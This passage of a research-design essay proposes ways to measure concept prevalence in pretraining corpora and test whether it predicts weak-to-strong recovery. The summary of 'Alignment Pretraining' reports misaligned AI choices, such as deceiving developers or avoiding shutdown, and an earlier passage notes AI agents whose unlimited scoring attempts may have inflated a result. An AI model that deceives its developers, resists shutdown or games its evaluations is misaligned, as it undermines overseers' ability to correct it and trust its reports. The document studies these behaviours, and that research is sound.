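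Recall is the share of all relevant text that the measure finds. To estimate it, the readers need documents chosen without the search term, because the matches don't include the text the measure missed. They mark the documents that concern the concept and check how many of those contain the term. This is slow for rare concepts. If one document in 200 judges something by its harmfulness, 2,000 random documents will contain only about ten. A loose filter can pick out likely documents, so that the readers go through many of those and fewer of the rest. They then weight the results to represent the whole corpus. The same sample can be used to estimate recall for all four measures.

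With both figures, a researcher can correct the count:

relevant documents ≈ matching documents × precision / recall

Suppose the word "sentiment" appears in 1 million documents, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 2%, because reviewers rarely use the word. The corrected estimate is 15 million documents. Suppose "harmful" appears in 2 million documents, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%. The corrected estimate is 4 million. After correction, harmfulness is about a quarter as common as sentiment, even though its raw count was twice as high.

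When recall is low, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the recall estimate. If the 2% was estimated from 200 relevant documents, its standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the true number of documents about sentiment could easily be from 10 to 30 million.

### A validated phrase list

A longer list of phrases can find text that displays sentiment or judges harm without naming the concept. For sentiment, the list might include "highly recommend", "waste of money" and "couldn't put it down". For harmfulness, it might include "puts people at risk", "is dangerous because" and "could be used to hurt".

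*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a system that could do much of the counting. It searches FineWeb, a large web corpus, for each term in a list, such as a list of keywords linked to misinformation. It returns the number of matches and excerpts that show how each term is used.

To validate a list of phrases, researchers could write it using one set of documents and test it on another. They would read a sample of matches for each phrase and drop phrases with low precision, such as "is dangerous because" if most of its matches came from discussions of chess openings. They would then estimate recall for the whole list. They should count documents that contain at least one phrase, because adding up the counts for each phrase would count a document with four of the phrases four times.

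The main danger is listing phrases more thoroughly for one concept than for another. Phrases for praise and complaint come to mind easily, so a researcher may list 60 for sentiment and 15 for harmfulness. The list would then match a larger share of the text about sentiment, making sentiment look more common even if it weren't. Correcting each count for its own recall addresses this. Using the same number of phrases for both concepts does not, because one phrase may be far more common than another. Another danger is taking phrases from the benchmark's own items, because the count would then partly measure leaked benchmark text.

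### A concept word near typical cases

Counting co-occurrences comes closer to measuring how often text makes a judgment. For sentiment, a study could count how often "disappointing" or "wonderful" appears within 100 tokens of "film", "hotel" or "novel". For harmfulness, it could look for "dangerous" or "unethical" near "phishing", "poison" or "stalking". Merullo and colleagues counted subjects and objects in a similar way. But sentiment and harmfulness are probably more like their commonsense relations than like facts, and such counts may be poor for commonsense relations.

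To check precision, the readers would mark whether the concept word applies to the case. For example, "We saw a film, then had a disappointing dinner" contains both "film" and "disappointing", but "disappointing" describes the dinner. Recall again comes from the random sample, as the share of its judging documents that contain one of the chosen pairs.

Common words also appear together by chance. In a corpus of a billion documents, if 2% contain "dangerous" and 3% contain "kitchen", about 600,000 documents will contain both even if the words are unrelated. A study should report how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance, or count only pairs within a narrow window of text, where chance pairs are less likely.

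The choice of cases matters even more. "Poison" and "bomb" are notorious, and writers often call them dangerous. Developers of AI assistants may care more about less obvious cases, such as a reply that helps an abusive husband find his wife's new address. A count based on the notorious cases would overstate how much of the corpus covers the judgement these developers need. Taking the cases from the task's training examples would help, as long as none come from the test set.

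### A classifier on a random sample

Researchers could use a language model as a classifier, which does not depend on particular words. The model would read 100,000 randomly drawn documents and mark those that judge a text by its sentiment or an action by the harm it could do. This is the only one of the four measures that directly targets text making such judgments. People would check the classifier by reading some marked and some unmarked documents.

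Classifier errors distort the measured share as follows:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose recall is 80% and the classifier wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents. If 5% of documents contain judgments of sentiment, the classifier marks 4.95%, which is almost exactly right. If 0.5% contain judgments of harmfulness, it marks about 1.4%, and about seven in ten of those are false positives. The measured difference between the two concepts is then less than fourfold, although the true difference is tenfold.

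Researchers can solve the equation for the true share, but they need to know the false-positive rate very accurately. If that rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected share for harmfulness would drop from 0.5% to about 0.25%. If only a thousand or so documents are marked, having a person check them all is safer.

Sampling can miss rare concepts. In a sample of 100,000 documents, a concept that appears in one document in a thousand will turn up about 100 times, with a standard error of about 10, but one that appears in one document in a million will probably not turn up at all. Finding it would require searching the whole corpus.

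The classifier is also a language model, and it may be worse at recognising concepts that were rare in its own pretraining corpus. Its recall would then be lowest for the rarest concepts, which would exaggerate the measured differences in prevalence. Its recall therefore needs to be checked separately for each concept, and the classifier should not be one of the models in the weak-to-strong experiment.

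### From a count to a variable

Counts for different concepts can range from a few dozen to hundreds of millions, so a study should usually take their logarithms. Otherwise, a few very common concepts would determine the result. Correcting a count means multiplying it by precision divided by recall. If that ratio is the same for every concept, the correction adds the same constant to every log count and doesn't change the correlation with recovery. The correction matters when the ratio differs between concepts, as it did between "sentiment" at 15 and "harmful" at 2. A study also needs a rule for counts of zero, which have no logarithm.

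The same review may appear on hundreds of websites. All the copies count as exposure, because the model trains on each of them, but they add no variety. A study could report both the total count and the number of distinct passages. A suffix array places passages that continue in the same way next to each other, which makes exact copies easy to spot. In one corpus that Liu and colleagues searched, the phrase "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times, always followed by "Approach". The full phrase is a textbook title, so the count is a poor measure of how much the corpus discusses AI.

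Within a single finished model, the number of occurrences and the share of the corpus give the same ranking and correlation, because every count is divided by the same total. The choice matters when a study compares models. "University of Washington" appears 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, more often than in RedPajama. But DCLM-baseline is about three times as large, so the phrase appears there only 0.7 times per million tokens, compared with 1.7 in RedPajama.

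*Dolma* (2024) reports that OLMo-1B was trained on nearly ten times as many tokens as Pythia, so a concept with the same share of both corpora would have appeared nearly ten times as often in OLMo-1B's training. The thresholds for facts suggest that the number of occurrences matters more than the share, but this is an open question for other kinds of concept. Some models are also trained on the same text more than once. StableLM 2 was trained on its 2 trillion tokens twice, so a count from its corpus would have to be doubled to give the model's exposure.

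### Separating leakage from prevalence

A leakage check searches the corpus for individual test items rather than their topic. Xu and colleagues take 50-character strings from each question, moving forward one word at a time, and look up each string in the corpus. They call an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings appear there, clean if fewer than 20% do, and suspicious if the share is in between.

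They tested 24 benchmarks. The share of dirty items in some of them was very different in the two corpora:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

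Everyday events are surely a common topic in DCLM-baseline, yet the check found no dirty HellaSwag items there. High prevalence can therefore occur with low leakage, so a study can separate their effects. The results also show that a study has to run the check on the corpus used to train its own models.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the dirty questions by whether they appeared with their answers. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 2.1% with the answer in ordinary prose, and 10.9% without the answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue.

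Exact matching will miss many restatements. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how easily this happens with code. Renaming a program's variables leaves only short matching pieces, which many other programs share. After renaming, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens. Rewording a science question would break up the matches in a similar way, so a leakage check could also search for passages with similar meaning and have people read the closest results.

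Removing leaked documents before pretraining can also leave some leaked text behind. To clean the Pile, Liu and colleagues deleted a document if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the evaluation data, which removed about 0.6% of documents. This rule catches near-copies of evaluation documents but would miss a single question on a long page, because a 50-token question accounts for only about 2% of the sequences on a 2,000-token page.

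A study of prevalence should therefore calculate the two quantities separately. It could leave documents that contain test items out of the prevalence count, then score recovery once on all test items and once on only the clean ones. Excluding the documents will barely change the count for a common concept, because a few hundred leaked pages are a tiny fraction of the millions that mention it. Excluding the leaked items could change recovery much more, and not only because of leakage. Questions that people copy around the web may be easier than the rest, in which case recovery could be lower on the clean items even if the model had never memorised an answer.

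The items in the weakly labelled training set need the same check. If the student memorized an item's correct answer during pretraining, it may be less likely to copy a wrong label from the supervisor. Leakage could then increase recovery even if every test item were clean.

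## Comparing tasks on models with open training data

The simplest test of the prevalence hypothesis compares each task's count with its recovery score, to see whether students recover more on tasks whose concepts appear more often in their pretraining text. This requires a model with a public pretraining corpus and recovery scores on many tasks, and existing work mostly has only one of the two. The designs below are proposals, and their example figures are invented.

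### Recovery scores on open models

EleutherAI's replication is a natural place to start because it covers 25 datasets. EleutherAI took the 22 from the 2023 study, used SciQ both with and without its supporting evidence, and added two more. It trained Llama 3 8B students on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. It trained every model for three passes with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and stopped the students early based on held-out weak labels.

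The supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four datasets (OpenBookQA and three from the ETHICS collection of moral judgements), so there was no gap to recover. A model with half a billion parameters probably can't make moral judgements that accurately, so the converted items may contain a cue that gives away the answer. PGR was positive on the other 21 datasets but varied strongly, and EleutherAI shows the individual values only in charts. The team released its code, so others could rerun the experiment to get the numbers.

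Those numbers would not be directly comparable with PGR based on accuracy. EleutherAI scored its models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. A student that ranks items well but has a badly placed cut-off scores high on this measure and low on accuracy. A bigger obstacle is that the developers of Qwen and Llama have not released their pretraining corpora, so outside researchers cannot count how often each task appears in them.

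The 180 runs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* have the same problem. The researchers also dropped three supervisors because students lost accuracy on some tasks, and the HellaSwag dataset because accuracies there were often below 60%, close to guessing. These exclusions were reasonable in that study but could ruin a prevalence study. If weak supervision tends to fail on rare concepts, discarding failures would remove the evidence of that pattern.

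In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report PGR for three tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to maths problems and checking computer programs. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. Most standard methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. On the chat task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which may have inflated the result.

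Recovery was 0.23 in one case and 0.97 in another with the same two models, corpora and task, so it cannot be a fixed property of a concept and a corpus. Comparing tasks makes sense only if they all use the same training method. That method should probably be plain finetuning on the weak labels, because a method that brought recovery close to 1 on every task would leave no differences for prevalence to explain.

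Results on models with searchable corpora cover far fewer tasks. Yao and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, but only for helpfulness and harmlessness. *EnsemW2S* (2024) reports accuracies for 15 pairs of Pythia models on QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another. With random data splits, all accuracies were between 50% and 53% for pairs whose supervisor had 70 or 160 million parameters. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model supervised one twice its size, the accuracies were 69% and 71%. The smallest Pythia models are therefore poor supervisors for a task like this, because labels at chance level don't indicate which task is intended.

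### A protocol for one model family

A study could go through the following steps and publish its choices for the first three before training any student:

1. Choose a family with a searchable corpus. OLMo 2 is convenient because infini-gram already has an index of its corpus, and Pythia is an older alternative. Olmo 3 is newer, but researchers outside Ai2 would probably have to build their own index.
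2. List the tasks and write down the concept that each one tests.
3. Choose one main measure of prevalence, validate it and count every concept.
4. Train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on each task, using the same recipe and at least five random seeds.
5. Regress student accuracy on the logarithm of prevalence, difficulty and the other covariates already justified, once with supervisor and ceiling accuracy included and once without.

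With a base-10 logarithm, the coefficient on prevalence is the number of points students gain when a concept is ten times as common. The plan should also include a test for whether the relationship is curved, because thresholds like those for facts would make it steep in one range and flat elsewhere.

The second step is difficult for some tasks. Of the 15 tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, two are about sentiment, which has a recognisable body of text. At least five test reading comprehension, and it is unclear what a researcher should count for those. Passages on any subject can test comprehension, so nearly all of the corpus might qualify. Two people could independently name the concept behind each task, and the study could drop the tasks on which they disagree, but that might remove many of the standard datasets.

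Researchers could instead build tasks around concepts they already know how to count. Each of the 24 factual relations that Merullo and colleagues analysed could become a set of true and false statements, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". All the tasks would have the same format, and the co-occurrence counts and a measure of salience already exist for OLMo. But because the tasks would cover only facts, the result might not apply to judgements such as whether a reply is harmful.

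Even with a 5,000-item test set, the random seed can noticeably change PGR. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that finetuning on a different random half of the training data changed about 11% of a model's predictions, or roughly 550 out of 5,000. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the accuracy of two such runs typically differs by about half a percentage point. The average gap between supervisor and ceiling in that study was 7.1 points, so a half-point difference in the student's accuracy changes PGR by about 0.07. Averaging over five seeds reduces this noise by more than half.

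### Safety and capability tasks

The list should include safety tasks, since the main practical question is whether success on familiar benchmarks carries over to them. The helpfulness and harmlessness preferences that Yao and colleagues used are obvious candidates. Ye's *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* reports that strong students outperform weak supervisors in all three areas. Parts of ETHICS may also work despite EleutherAI's near-perfect scores. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, a ceiling model scored 86.5% on the commonsense part, which leaves room for differences.

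Lower average recovery on safety tasks would be very weak evidence about the effect of prevalence. The two groups of tasks may also differ in label noise, in the pattern of the supervisors' mistakes and in format, since many safety datasets record which of two replies a rater preferred. Any of these differences could produce a gap in recovery.

The same difference can also create a false correlation across the full list. Suppose that whether a task is about safety accounts for half of the variance in both recovery and log prevalence, with safety tasks lower on both. Even if prevalence has no relationship with recovery inside either group, the correlation across all the tasks will be 0.5. With 40 tasks, a correlation that large has a p-value of about 0.001.

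The regression therefore needs a term for whether a task is a safety task or a capability task, so that the estimate comes from comparing tasks within each group. It would also help to mix the task types, for example by including safety tasks with fairly definite answers, such as recognising a racial slur, and capability tasks based on preferences, such as choosing the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis.

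### How many tasks a study needs

The number of tasks limits what the comparison can detect. A correlation r can be converted into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) when there are n independent tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual two-sided 5% level, a study needs z to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)²

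For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and the study needs about 85 tasks. The table shows, for each study size, the smallest correlation that the study has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Independent tasks | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 22 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

The 22 datasets from 2023 are therefore enough to detect only a strong relationship. Even if a study of that size found a correlation of exactly zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.42 to 0.42. A correlation across 22 tasks also has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so if the true value were 0.3, every significant positive result would overstate it by at least 40%. Each covariate in the regression uses up roughly one task's worth of information, which is a bigger loss with 22 tasks than with 100.

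### Measurement error and related tasks

These calculations assume perfect measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences, with the rest being error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of prevalence × reliability of recovery)

With a reliability of 0.6 for prevalence and 0.7 for recovery, a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32. The number of tasks needed to detect it rises from 30 to 73. With 22 tasks, a study would need a true correlation of about 0.87 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

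If researchers know the reliabilities, they can divide the observed correlation by 0.65 to estimate the true one. This removes the bias but doesn't improve the chance of detection, because the interval widens by the same factor. The reliabilities are also hard to estimate. Comparing random seeds overstates the reliability of the recovery scores, because all the runs share the quirks of one dataset. Researchers could better check recovery by testing some concepts on two datasets each, such as sentiment in film reviews and sentiment in tweets, and seeing how closely the scores agree. Two phrase lists written by different people would give a similar check on prevalence.

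Related tasks also reduce the effective sample size. EleutherAI's two versions of SciQ contain the same questions, so together they provide little more information about prevalence than one version would. The problem is less obvious for four reading-comprehension datasets, but a student that does unusually well on one will probably do well on the others.

If tasks come in families of m, the members of a family share the same prevalence, and their recoveries have a correlation of c once prevalence is taken into account, the effective number of tasks is

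n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

A hundred tasks in 20 families of five, with c at 0.5, give about as much information as 33 independent tasks. This raises the smallest detectable correlation from 0.28 to 0.47. Adding a sixth sentiment dataset would therefore help much less than adding a task from a new family, such as map reading. Uncertainty estimates should also treat families rather than tasks as the independent units, for example by resampling whole families.

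Training more pairs of models on the same tasks doesn't solve this, because all students from one family are pretrained on the same corpus. Twelve pairs and 15 tasks would give 180 recovery scores but only 15 values of prevalence to compare them with.

### Following each task through pretraining

Even a large comparison between tasks could mistake difficulty for rarity. One remedy is to compare each task with itself at different points in pretraining, when the student had seen different amounts of relevant text. Researchers would take several checkpoints of one model, finetune each on the same weak labels, and fit

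recovery = task effect + step effect + b × log(cumulative count) + error

The task effect is a separate constant for each task. It absorbs whatever stays the same across checkpoints, including the answer format, the noise in the test labels and the supervisor's mistakes, which are fixed because the weak labels never change. The step effect is a separate constant for each checkpoint and absorbs improvements that all tasks share as the model becomes more capable. The coefficient b then reflects whether a task gains more than the others when its count rises faster than theirs. The ceiling also rises, so it needs measuring at every checkpoint.

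The amount of compute needed seems manageable. Yao and colleagues covered 471 checkpoints with two tasks and five seeds, which comes to 4,710 weakly trained students. A study with 50 tasks, eight checkpoints and five seeds would need 2,000 students and 2,000 ceiling models. Merullo and colleagues have shown how to count terms in the training data up to each of eight OLMo checkpoints.

If the developer shuffled the corpus well, this regression has very little usable variation in the log count. OLMo-7B had trained on 41 billion tokens at the first of those eight checkpoints and 2 trillion at the last. In a shuffled corpus, the counts for film reviews, tensor calculus and toxic chemicals all grow by about the same factor of 49 over that span. The log count is then nearly the sum of a constant for the task and a constant for the checkpoint, so the task and checkpoint effects absorb almost all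 of its variation.

The remaining variation is mostly due to chance. A term that occurs a million times in 2 trillion tokens should occur about 20,500 times in the first 41 billion, give or take 143, or 0.7%. Real occurrences cluster in documents, so the variation would be somewhat larger, but still tiny. It is substantial only for rare terms. A term that occurs 1,000 times in total should occur about 20 times by the first checkpoint, give or take four or five.

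The design is more informative if recovery depends on passing a threshold. Researchers could replace the log count in the regression with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the cumulative count reaches a threshold such as 1,000. In a shuffled corpus of 2 trillion tokens, a concept with 50,000 occurrences would reach it after 40 billion tokens, one with 5,000 after 400 billion, and one with 1,250 after 1.6 trillion. The hypothesis predicts that recovery on the three tasks will rise at those three points in training. Nobody knows the right threshold for concepts such as harmfulness, so researchers could estimate it on half of the tasks and test it on the other half.

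A late rise could also occur because models take longer to learn hard concepts. If those concepts are also rare, recovery would rise in the predicted order even if the counts had no effect. The task effect removes a constant difference in difficulty but not a difference in learning speed. Adding an interaction between a measure of human difficulty and the training step would help account for that difference.

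Changing the mixture of text partway through pretraining creates more useful variation. If the share of mathematics triples, the count for algebra starts to grow faster than the count for film reviews, and researchers can use the regression to test whether recovery on algebra also rises faster. But the counts for geometry, proofs and computer code would probably grow faster too, so researchers could not be sure which text had helped. A cumulative count also gives a page from the first day of training the same weight as one from the last, although the model may have partly forgotten the earlier page.

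Measuring 50 tasks at eight checkpoints gives 400 observations that are not independent, so the analysis should resample whole tasks, or whole families of related tasks.

### Two models trained on different corpora

Another way to hold the task constant is to give it to two finished models that learned from different text. OLMo-7B learned from Dolma and Pythia-6.9B from the Pile. For each task, researchers would calculate both differences and fit

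recovery(OLMo) − recovery(Pythia) = a + b × [log prevalence(Dolma) − log prevalence(Pile)] + error

If a task is equally hard for both models, its difficulty shifts both recoveries by the same amount and cancels out. The constant a absorbs any general advantage of one model over the other. A supervisor from a third model family should label the data once for both students, so that label quality doesn't differ between them.

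Suppose OLMo has a recovery of 0.50 on film reviews and 0.35 on legal questions, and Pythia has 0.30 on both. OLMo then leads by 0.20 on reviews and 0.05 on law. If reviews make up a larger share of Dolma than of the Pile, and legal text makes up a smaller share, OLMo's larger lead on reviews fits the hypothesis. Its overall lead is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The comparison also reduces the problem that raw counts need different corrections for different concepts. If the correction for "sentiment" is the same in Dolma as in the Pile, subtracting one log count from the other cancels it, so even a crude word count could be useful.

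But the outcome becomes noisier because it combines the errors of two recovery scores. If each score has a reliability of 0.7 and the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 across tasks, the reliability of the difference is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. If the difference in prevalence has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24, and detecting it would take about 129 tasks.

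The two models also differ in architecture, tokenizer, training length and data order. The constant a removes effects of these differences that are the same for every task, but not those that favour particular tasks. For instance, a model that handles long inputs better might do better on legal questions whatever its corpus contains.

Comparing GPT-J with Pythia-6.9B could show how much recovery varies for reasons other than the corpus. The two models are close in size and were trained on the same corpus, so every concept has the same prevalence for both. Differences in their recovery must come from architecture, training or chance. If recovery differs between OLMo and Pythia by no more than it differs between GPT-J and Pythia, these other factors could account for most of the difference between OLMo and Pythia.

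Correlated topics are harder to deal with. A corpus with more court opinions also has more long documents, formal argument and discussion of crime. If a student pretrained on it recovers better on legal questions, any of those could be the reason. Adding counts of the neighbouring topics to the regression would help only if they didn't vary together across the two corpora.

### Counts from a corpus the model never saw

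A placebo test can check whether a correlation comes from what the model read. Researchers would repeat the comparison between tasks using counts from a corpus the model wasn't trained on. For Pythia, they could use the 2025 web crawls in infini-gram mini's index, which are several years newer than the Pile, Pythia's training data. If those counts predict recovery as well as the Pile's do, prevalence may be a proxy for something else. For example, popular subjects may be simpler or have cleaner datasets.

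However, the test is weak when the two corpora resemble each other. Film reviews are common and tensor calculus is rare in almost any large collection of web text. Suppose log counts from the two corpora correlate at 0.9, and those from the true corpus correlate with recovery at 0.4. Even if exposure to the true corpus is the whole explanation, the placebo counts will correlate with recovery at 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. A placebo that predicts recovery almost as well as the true counts is therefore expected under the hypothesis and does not refute it.

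A more informative test adjusts for the placebo counts and checks whether the real counts still predict recovery. In this example, the adjustment lowers the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.19, which raises the number of tasks needed to detect it from 47 to about 224.

Spangher and colleagues relied on the same resemblance when they used Dolma in place of corpora they could not obtain. A closer match makes Dolma a better substitute for those corpora but would make it a worse placebo.

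Researchers can strengthen the test by favouring tasks whose concepts are common in one corpus and rare in the other. They would choose these tasks before measuring any recovery, by counting a large pool of candidate concepts in both corpora. If this lowered the correlation between the two sets of counts from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected placebo correlation would fall to 0.20. The real counts would keep a correlation of about 0.35 after the adjustment, which 62 tasks would be enough to detect.

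## Setting prevalence by experiment

Researchers can avoid the confounders in existing corpora by setting how much text about each concept a model is trained on and choosing at random which concepts get more.

### Extra text before the weak labels

Burns and colleagues came closest to setting prevalence by experiment when they trained their reward-modelling students on the task's unlabelled text before giving them any weak labels. The text included every candidate reply to each conversation, even those that raters liked least, so it did not directly show which reply was better. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose by "approximately 10-20%", even when the ceiling model received the same extra training.

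The 10–20% increase from the extra text must be in percentage points. The extra text and ideal stopping together raised PGR for reward modelling from about 10% to roughly 30–40%, close to the results for language tasks and chess. Ideal stopping accounts for only about 5 points of that rise, and a relative increase of 10–20% could not produce the rest.

This experiment tests the prevalence hypothesis on only one task, though. It compares a student trained on none of the text with one trained on all of it, so it can't show whether recovery climbs steadily, jumps or levels off as the amount of text increases. It also had no comparison student trained on the same amount of other conversation, so the gain may have come from practice with the chat format. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models to rule out leakage from replies by humans or stronger models, but they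 did not try it.

Withholding the extra text from the weak supervisor, as this experiment did, is worth keeping because the supervisor's labels stay the same while the student's exposure changes.

### Experiments that changed the pretraining text

Other teams have controlled the pretraining data and then measured what they could elicit from the model, but none of them used weak labels.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining data. They pretrained OLMo-1B on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from the forum 4chan at six levels, from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models at each level, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

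To measure salience, they trained linear probes to recognise toxic text using each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none (p = 0.0002). The average difference was only about one percentage point, but the 4chan model also had more heads with highly accurate probes. This is experimental evidence that prevalence increases salience, whereas the other evidence is mostly correlational.

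The team then tried to make the models less toxic. Their methods included supervised finetuning on good replies and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the text the models then wrote in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset.

| Share of 4chan in pretraining | After supervised finetuning | After DPO |
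|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Without any correction, the model with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one (49.5 against 41.4). After DPO it was much less toxic. Steering, which shifts the activations of chosen heads away from the toxic direction during generation, had a similar effect. In its weakest form, it lowered toxicity to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the 10% model. Above 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

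The benefit depended heavily on the later training. Raising the share of 4chan data from 0 to 15% improved the result by 12 points with DPO but by less than 2 with supervised finetuning, which is closer to weak-to-strong training. Li and colleagues also measured how the model writes after training on good data, whereas a recovery experiment would measure how well it classifies toxicity after training on partly wrong labels. Because they kept the amount of clean text constant, adding 4chan data also increased the total amount of text, and it added slang and politics as well as abuse.

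Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found something like a threshold when they varied how much of a rarer kind of story problem went into pretraining. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic maths problems, each combining a chain of arithmetic with a surface story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models saw one kind of story with chains of 2 to 20 operations, and the rarer kind only with the simplest two-operation chains.

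They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on 200,000 problems of all lengths, half from each kind of story. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got every step right. When the rarer kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, but at 1% they succeeded even on chains of 20 operations.

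The failure at 0.1% is surprising because 0.1% of 10 billion tokens is 10 million tokens. If a short problem takes about 200 tokens, the models were trained on about 50,000 problems, far more than the few thousand co-occurrences that sufficed for facts in the OLMo models. But these models were much smaller than the OLMo models, and they had to learn a skill rather than facts.

Part of the threshold may come from reinforcement learning. A model that never solves a problem never gets a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Weak labels give an answer for every item, including those the student would always get wrong, so recovery might start at a lower dose or rise more gradually.

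*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied a trait closer to honesty and harmlessness. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

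Each test question described a situation and two possible actions, and the model chose which one an AI assistant would take. The team wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents on similar situations for each question in one set, and none for another set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, such as deceiving developers or avoiding a shutdown.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
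|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect remained after all four models went through the same finetuning and DPO. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

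These figures measure what a model tends to do, not how easily weak labels draw out a concept. Both sets of added documents gave a model more text about AI misconduct and how to avoid it, yet the two models' behaviour changed in opposite directions. Either model could be good at recognising misaligned actions. After later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which hints at this. That resembles the 4chan result, but it did not hold for some models that got the same kind of documents late in pretraining. The team also had the budget for only one run per condition.

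In all three studies, each model gets a single dose, so a proper comparison requires many models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Hubble* by giving different texts different doses within one model. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other short texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. They inserted the copies into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens and trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

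The team chose the number of copies at random, so simple texts were no more likely to be common than difficult ones. They then measured how well the models remembered the texts. After 16 copies, for instance, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always fill in a missing detail of a biography if the prompt supplied the rest. The team did not train the models further or use a supervisor.

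The benchmark questions do provide evidence about leakage. On three benchmarks, inserting a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on the inserted questions. The models had memorised the answers without getting better at the task. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly stayed the same, and it fell on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

### A randomised experiment

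The design below combines random doses with weak supervision. It is a proposal, and its example figures are invented.

Researchers would start by making up 50 concepts, each with a new name and a fixed rule that determines the correct labels. For instance, a sale might be "dravish" if the seller delivers before being paid and the buyer is a stranger. Since the word is new, ordinary web text contains nothing about dravish sales, so the researchers know exactly how much text about them the model sees in pretraining.

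For each concept, a language model would write 10,000 different documents of about 500 tokens, such as letters, news reports and stories, that describe sales and judge whether they are dravish. It would also write 10,000 filler documents that describe similar sales but never name or apply the concept. Each model in the experiment would train on 10,000 documents per concept, and only the mixture would change. For example, a dose of 100 would be 100 documents that use the concept and 9,900 filler documents. This keeps the amount of text about sellers, strangers and late payment the same at every dose, which simply comparing more text with less text would not do.

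In total, this adds 250 million tokens to a corpus of 20 billion, or 1.25%. The researchers would need to generate a million documents, which is feasible given that Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million.

The researchers would randomly divide the concepts into five groups of ten and rotate the doses across five models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
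| Group 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Group 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Group 5 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each concept gets every dose once and each model contains all five doses, so an easy concept or a model that turns out well raises the scores at every dose equally.

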